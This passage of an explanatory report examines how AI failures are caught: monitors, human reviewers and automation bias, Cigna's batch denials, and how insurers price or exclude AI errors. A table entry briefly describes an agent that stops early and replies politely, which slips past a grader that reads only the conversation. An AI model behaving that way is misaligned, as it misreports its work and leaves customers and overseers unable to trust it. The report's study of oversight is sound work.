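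| A group with many errors grows, such as System B's Portuguese claims | Drift test, if the files record the group | Spot checks and appeals | Service-error monitor |
| A new kind of input arrives, such as scooter claims | Out-of-distribution detector, if the inputs look clearly different | Spot checks | Service-error monitor, and often confidence |
| A network makes a fluent mistake on an ordinary input, such as *com* for *sem* | Second model with access to the recording, sometimes | The patient or doctor, if they see the transcript | Service-error monitor, drift test and out-of-distribution detector |
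| A threshold stops working at a new hospital | Test on locally checked cases | Later diagnoses | Ranking scores and saliency maps |
| The right answers change but the inputs look the same, as after a new law | None of the automatic monitors described here | Spot checks under the new rules, and appeals | Drift test, confidence and accuracy estimates without labels |
| An agent stops early and replies politely | Direct check of the database | Customer complaints | Service-error monitor, and a grader that reads only the conversation |
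| Glare or fog degrades a car's cameras | Possibly a different type of sensor | Camera-based warning, in some of the Tesla crashes | Camera-based warning, in others |

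## Studies of human reviewers

The claims handler at Marta Silva's insurer could have overruled the risk network, but agreed with it after reading the English summary of her medical notes. Companies and regulators often count on human reviewers to catch errors that tests and monitors miss. In experiments, many reviewers follow a system's wrong advice even when they can see the evidence against it. They do better when they have information the system lacks and time to use it.

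### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the system under review. Silva's handler had only a summary that repeated the speech network's mistake, but the recording would have exposed it. Reviewers also need time to examine such evidence and the authority to act on it. Authority alone doesn't help much. A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, though the assistant was free to give the right answer. Without feedback on which of their approvals were wrong, reviewers can't learn when to distrust a system.

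Reviewers can also add errors. If a network gets a share e of cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but wrongly changes a share b of the correct decisions, the error rate after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × b

Suppose a network gets 200 of 10,000 claims wrong. A handler who corrects half of these errors but also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions removes 100 errors and adds 98, so the total falls only to 198. If the network made only 20 errors, the same handler would raise the total to about 110.

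### Wrong advice in medical imaging

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the clearest estimate of automation bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

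| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the mammograms and choose any category, yet even the most experienced group were misled by more than half of the wrong suggestions. The table compares readings made with right suggestions to those made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so part of the gap may be due to right suggestions improving accuracy. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't show how often radiologists would miss a real product's errors.

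*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment, in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 7 in 30 readings unremarkable, compared with 19 in 30 without AI. Very experienced readers called 19 in 30 unremarkable both with and without it. Expertise seems to protect reviewers, though more in some tasks than in others.

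### Reviewing language models

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment, gave trainee radiologists risk estimates from a language model along with breast images. Wrong estimates had no clear effect on how the trainees categorised the images, but significantly worsened their decisions about what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. An insurer that only asked whether its handlers had noticed a problem would therefore overestimate how often they acted on it.

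*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged a model's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. In one study, none of the simple review procedures had an overall advantage, though showing arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In the other, people who researched a question online became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The paper also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that its success probably depended on reviewers who had knowledge the model lacked.

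The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A claims system would discourage corrections in the same way if it let handlers approve a refusal with one click but required a written reason to overrule it.

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so telling doctors to be more sceptical would not have helped them here.

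Doctors in a working clinic don't always copy what a model writes, either. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by physicians who didn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a rare false statement.

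### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. To compare studies that used different scales, they calculated

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups and s is the standard deviation of the scores (with a small correction for sample size). People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better on its own, with a g of −0.35.

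Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern, mostly in older systems. The new figures deserve some caution because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Also, many of the tasks involved writing or creative work rather than review.

People and AI working together are sometimes more accurate than either alone. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested several tasks in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The likely reason is that people were good enough at recognising birds to tell when to overrule the AI, but couldn't tell with the reviews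 because they were close to guessing.

Telling participants where the AI tended to fail also helped them catch its errors, but this works only for known failure modes. Vaccaro's group found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

### Child welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides unusually good evidence from a real workplace. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a statistical tool to score calls about possible child neglect or abuse from 1 to 20. Staff then decided whether to investigate. A technical fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some scores were wrong.

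The staff noticed many of the cases where the score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15% of the others, so the staff's suspicions were often justified.

Staff did less well with scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, which staff could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 57% of the calls marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked calls.

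The staff had most of what Silva's handler lacked. They had time to listen to the caller and open the original records, which the fault had not corrupted, and they had learned to make these decisions before they had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well, since they would never have worked without a score.

### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large US health insurer. PxDx checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or treatment. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that doctors signed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

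PxDx was a matching procedure and is not known to be a neural network. A person could read the list and dispute any entry, so this case shows that review can become a formality even when the system is simple. In 1.2 seconds, a doctor would be even less likely to find a fault in an opaque network's output.

Cost explains much of the speed. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal ordinarily could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore paid such claims without checking them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than careful review would have cost.

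The doctors also received little feedback, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient, himself a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and says it used the process to speed up payment for common, low-cost services. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a refusal. The refusals determined who paid for care that patients had already received.

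Patients sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Assuming at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, the court held that Cigna could not reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and those three had evidently been unable to tell how Cigna reached its decisions. In a joint stipulation of August 2026, the two sides proposed a schedule under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

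### Do oversight rules protect people or systems?

Ben Green (2022) of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse because an agency can adopt a flawed system, cite human oversight as a safeguard, and blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

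De-Arteaga and colleagues argue against full automation because technical faults are always possible, and staff who are free to disagree can limit the damage. A reviewer can also consider facts that no database contains, such as Silva's account of her neck.

The imaging experiments support Green's doubts about reviewers who see a suggestion before forming their own view. The Allegheny study shows that those doubts don't apply to every reviewer, and Green's proposal to demand evidence for each form of oversight allows for such exceptions. Experiments on individual reviewers can't test whether oversight rules make flawed systems more acceptable. The lawsuits offer some evidence that they do, since Cigna defends PxDx by pointing to its doctors' approval, and UnitedHealth does the same with nH Predict. But the promise of a doctor's decision also gave Cigna's patients grounds to sue. Removing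 requirements for a doctor's decision without adopting Green's stricter ones would leave customers with less protection.

### Better ways to review

The most independent check is a blind second reading, in which the reviewer decides without seeing the system's answer. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* explains that AI can replace one of them, sort the images by risk, or advise a radiologist during the reading. Only replacing a radiologist keeps the initial judgements separate. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested this arrangement on 55,581 women. Two radiologists and the AI read every woman's mammogram, which allowed a comparison on the same images. One radiologist plus AI found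 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250. Replacing a radiologist would save one reading per woman, but an insurer that has no blind reading would have to pay to add one. At half an hour per claim, blind readings of 10,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements.

Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this reduces over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared several such designs in *To Trust or to Think* and found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Reviewers may also abandon a sound first judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed their rating because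 the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves.

Managers can also add known errors to the work being reviewed, as airports do by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. This practice addresses people's tendency to miss rare targets, which Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People looking for tools in simulated luggage missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe's team reduced such misses with short practice sessions in which targets were common and people received feedback. This evidence comes from visual searches, and claims handlers may respond differently.

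Seeding also measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. If an insurer plants 50 errors and its handlers catch 20, their catch rate is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The insurer must remove the planted errors before they affect a customer. It can also plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of, such as swapping "with" and "without" in a transcript.

Random audits can find other kinds of error too, because the expert needs no list of what to look for. The US inspector general's estimate of wrongly refused Medicare requests came from such an audit. But auditors spend most of their time on sound decisions. If 1% of approved decisions are wrong, 300 half-hour audits would take 150 hours and find about three errors. If the insurer handled 10,000 claims a year, those audits would have a 3% chance of including Silva's.

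## How insurers price and exclude the failures of AI systems

Silva's insurer could buy insurance against its networks' mistakes. The seller would only need to estimate their total cost. It wouldn't need to know which customer the speech network will harm next, just as a fire insurer doesn't need to know which house will burn. Insurers' decisions to cover or exclude AI are therefore much better evidence of whether total losses are predictable than of whether anyone can foresee a particular failure.

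### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges AI risks by six conditions adapted from a 1982 list by Berliner. Losses should happen by chance, and the customer should not cause them on purpose. The insurer should be able to estimate their likelihood and size. Losses should also be mostly independent of one another and have a maximum size, and both sides should find the premium acceptable. The conditions on estimation, independence and maximum size are the hardest for AI risks to meet.

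An insurer needs a history of past losses to estimate future ones. Suppose it sells 300 companies $1 million of AI cover each, and none of them makes a claim in the first year. By the rule of three, the chance of a claim could still be as high as 1% a year. If every claim costs the full $1 million, the fair price of a policy is between almost nothing and $10,000 a year.

The maximum loss is easier to control, because the insurer can write a limit into each policy. But a limit of $1 million on each of 10,000 policies still allows a total loss of $10 billion if every policyholder claims the full amount at once. The limits protect the insurer only if that is very unlikely, which depends on how strongly the losses are correlated.

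### Why a small correlation matters

Let X be 1 if a policy has a loss in a given year and 0 if it doesn't. If the probability of a loss is p, the variance of X is p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between any two policies, their covariance is r × p(1 − p). The variance of the total number of losses adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

np(1 − p) + n(n − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

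With 10,000 policies and a 1% chance of loss on each, the insurer expects 100 losses. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the total will rarely exceed 130. If the correlation r between any two losses is only 0.01, the variance is about 101 times as large, and the standard deviation rises to about 100.

| Policies | Expected losses | Standard deviation if r = 0 | Standard deviation if r = 0.01 |
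|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 9,950 |

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier, but not in the last column, because the standard deviation there grows as fast as the expected losses.

A rare shared fault is enough to produce this correlation. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100, each policy has a 0.9% chance of a loss, and that in the other year a flaw in a model used by every customer raises the chance to 10.9%. The average is still 1%, and r is exactly 0.01. The insurer can expect about 90 losses in an ordinary year and about 1,090 in the bad year. It has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a bad year, and until one comes, its records will look just like those of independent losses.

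In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods and cause thousands of identical claims. According to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, flaws in widely used models may also cause losses in many industries and countries at once. Insurers can limit hurricane losses by spreading policies across several coasts, but this may not limit losses from AI, because customers on different coasts may use the same language model.

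### Exclusions since late 2025

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they might cover its errors by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons compares it to the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses nobody had priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

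In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

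Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a model that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A speech network that writes a medical note clearly fits this definition. A court may have to decide whether a risk score of 0.70 counts as a "response".

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal (2026) that AI will create exposures "that were never contemplated before". He argued that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some customers at all. In July 2026 he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms, and no leading court case had tested them.

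W. R. Berkley proposed an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and fiduciary duties. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that it would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI is a minor part of a product. AIG and Great American also asked US regulators to approve exclusions. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a wide-ranging technology and that claims will probably increase. Approval would let AIG use its exclusions later, so the request doesn't show that it has stopped covering AI.

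In PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, two people in the industry gave different reasons for insurers' caution. Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic said of AI outputs, "It's too much of a black box". Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), said, "Nobody knows who's liable if things go wrong".

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer QBE says it treats AI as amplifying known risks rather than creating a new one. But some in the industry are discussing narrow exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organisations, the situation where the variance formula predicts the most trouble.

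### Policies that pay for AI errors

Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. In one type of policy, a software company promises its customers a certain result, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a guarantee that a model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions.

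Munich Re first examines how the developer built the model and looks for likely problems, such as unrepresentative training data. It then estimates from past results how likely the model is to underperform. *Insuring AI*, a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter (Prosiegel, 2023), lists stress tests and checks of how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Checking subsets could reveal a pattern like System B's errors on Portuguese claims if someone divided the data by language. The premium depends on the model's quality and stability.

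Munich Re has also helped develop methods for these estimates. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) estimates the probability that the right answer lies within a chosen distance of a model's prediction. In a simplified version, if 960 of 1,000 checked repair estimates were within $500 of the garage bill, the next one has about a 96% chance of being that close. The method works without access to the network's weights, but the next photograph must come from the same source as the checked ones. The team also tested the method on shifted inputs.

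The hard part of pricing the fraud guarantee is estimating the chance of a distribution shift, which past results may not reveal. Suppose a model's true catch rate is 99.2% on 10,000 frauds a year, and the insurer pays $1,000 for each miss beyond the 100 that the guarantee allows. The model misses 80 on average, and if the misses are independent, it has only about a 1% chance of missing more than 100. But if criminals change their methods and the catch rate falls to 98%, the model misses about 200 and the insurer owes about $100,000. Almost the whole premium therefore depends on the chance of such a shift. Prosiegel's presentation also focuses on changes in the data as the source of performance risk.

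For generative AI, Munich Re ties its evaluation to one specified task and wants developers to restrict what users can ask. Both sides must also clearly define what counts as a hallucination. If the customer's product relies on another company's language model, Munich Re may pause the cover when it expects or detects a significant decline in that model's performance. It may also change the guaranteed level or the price. These terms make failures easier to insure by returning some of the least predictable risk to the customer.

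Munich Re's policies can pay out even when no one is legally liable, which avoids the problem Dattani described. In one example Munich Re gives, a bank uses a model to value properties for mortgages, and the policy covers losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. The insurer therefore doesn't have to list the mistakes in advance.

PYMNTS reports that Mosaic, Bertram's company, already covered some AI-enhanced software when he spoke of a black box, but had declined to insure large language models. Mosaic later joined with Munich Re to offer up to €15 million in cover for defined performance failures, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*. The new cover is consistent with Bertram's remark because an insurer can measure whether a model misses an agreed target without understanding why, but can't easily list everything a general chatbot might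 do wrong.

Other insurers pay out under broader conditions. Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* describes a policy that pays legal costs and damages when an AI system does not perform as intended. The failures Chaucer lists include hallucinations, declining performance and other deviations from expected behaviour.

| Policy | What it pays for | Limit |
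|---|---|---|
| Mosaic and Munich Re | A model misses a defined performance standard | €15 million |
| Armilla | Other people's claims after an AI system fails to perform as intended | $25 million per organisation |
| AIUC | Liability for AI failures, with cover tied to an audit | $50 million |

Policy wording such as "deviations from expected behaviour" covers much of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, the failures nobody has thought of. Insurers can accept this because the policy limit caps their payout, so selling such policies doesn't show that they can foresee how AI systems will fail.

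Leung's team compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the entries with a public position, 53% were claims of cover, 20% were exclusions and the rest were unclear. These percentages don't represent the whole market well, because 14 of the 26 items were AI policies or extensions and the team often relied on marketing material. The team found no public product that covered the combined losses when one underlying model fails for many customers at once. They judged that hallucination met all six conditions for insurability, but that the failure of a shared model did not meet the conditions for independence, maximum loss and price.

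### Pricing driverless cars in a new city

An insurer of driverless cars has more data than an insurer of chatbots, but the data may come from the wrong city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes a way to use crash records from some cities to set prices in others. It builds on credibility theory, which actuaries use to combine a small record with a larger one. The estimated crash rate for a city is

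Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

where Z = w / (w + K). Here w is the distance driven in the city, and K is large when results vary a lot within each city and small when the cities truly differ. More driving therefore gives a city's own record more weight.

Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The rates are in crashes per million miles.

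| City | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight Z | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin had the highest rate, but it had so few miles that its estimate moves most of the way back to the average of 5.59. The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, which is how much driving a city would need before its own record counted for half of its price.

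A city where the cars have never driven has no record, so Z is zero and the basic method gives it the average. Jang's extension gives more weight to similar cities. A small neural network compares areas by features such as roads, junctions, population density and human crash rates. By this measure, Boston is most like San Francisco, and Denver is most like Austin and Phoenix. The full model also accounts for weather, night driving and the version of the driving software.

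The forecasts for new cities are very uncertain. For Miami, the middle estimate is 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.045 to 11.3. The top of that range is about 250 times the bottom, so the range is too wide to set a useful price. The ranges are 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston and 0.20 to 3.9 for Denver.

The middle estimates also look too low. All three are between 0.68 and 1.18, although no city in the data had a rate below 2.90. This is probably because the published formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by roughly six. Including it would raise the estimates to about 4 for Miami, 6 for Denver and 7 for Boston, close to the rates in the existing cities. It would probably also narrow the ranges, because the data determine the combined effect of the base rate and the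 version much more precisely than either one alone. The printed forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how uncertain the crash rate in a new city is.

Jang also tested the method by predicting each city from the other three. Comparing cities by similarity did no better than simpler ways of combining their records. All of these methods did far better than using a single rate for every city, which shows that cities differ. Jang describes this as an improvement over "no pooling", but using a single rate is complete pooling. In simulations where the similarity measure was correct by design, it took about 12 cities to detect its advantage reliably.

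The demonstration counts all reported crashes, whoever was at fault. These are about ten times as frequent as the liability claims in Swiss Re's 25.3-million-mile study, so an insurer would need to use its own claims data instead. Because nearly all the crashes come from one labelled version, the data also can't be used to estimate how a new release changes the risk, and a new release led Waymo's cars to pass school buses. The model assumes that crashes are independent once the rate is known, so it leaves out days when one fault affects many cars. Better data from more cities would make the price for ordinary crashes more accurate but wouldn't solve the problem of shared faults.

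### Unpredictable failures or missing data

Bertram's remark and Munich Re's right to pause cover suggest that insurers find some AI failures hard to predict. But several facts also fit a simpler explanation, that the records are short and the law is unsettled. In October 2026, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, referred to "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover, while American ones concentrate on exclusions (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). Companies in both countries can use the same models, so law and competition probably explain the difference better than the networks do.

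Insurers also write some exclusions in response to disputes that have little to do with wrong outputs, such as lawsuits over the books used to train a network. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases.

Leung and colleagues call exclusion a choice about market structure, because other insurers cover many of the same risks. Their argument is persuasive for single errors, such as a hallucinated legal citation, but less so for a fault in a shared model, which they found no insurer covered. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that individual AI errors are unusually unpredictable. The lack of cover for shared faults is better evidence that insurers can't yet estimate how many errors will occur together.

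Insurers could collect data that would help separate these explanations.

| Data | Expected result if records are short or the law is unclear | Expected result if failures are hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast losses compared with later claims, for each model version | Forecasts improve as claims accumulate | Forecasts keep missing after updates and in new uses |
| Prices and exclusions before and after major court rulings on liability | Prices fall and exclusions become narrower | Little changes |
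| Dated claims labelled with the underlying model | Customers who share a model rarely claim together | Claims cluster by model in ways the insurer did not forecast |

The third kind of data will be hard to collect. Chubb, another large insurer, warns its customers that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims, such as privacy breaches or negligent advice. If claims handlers don't record which model was involved, an insurer could pay for AI errors for years without building a record of them. Munich Re is better placed to make the first comparison, since its policies specify the model and its expected performance, and it has sold them for eight years.
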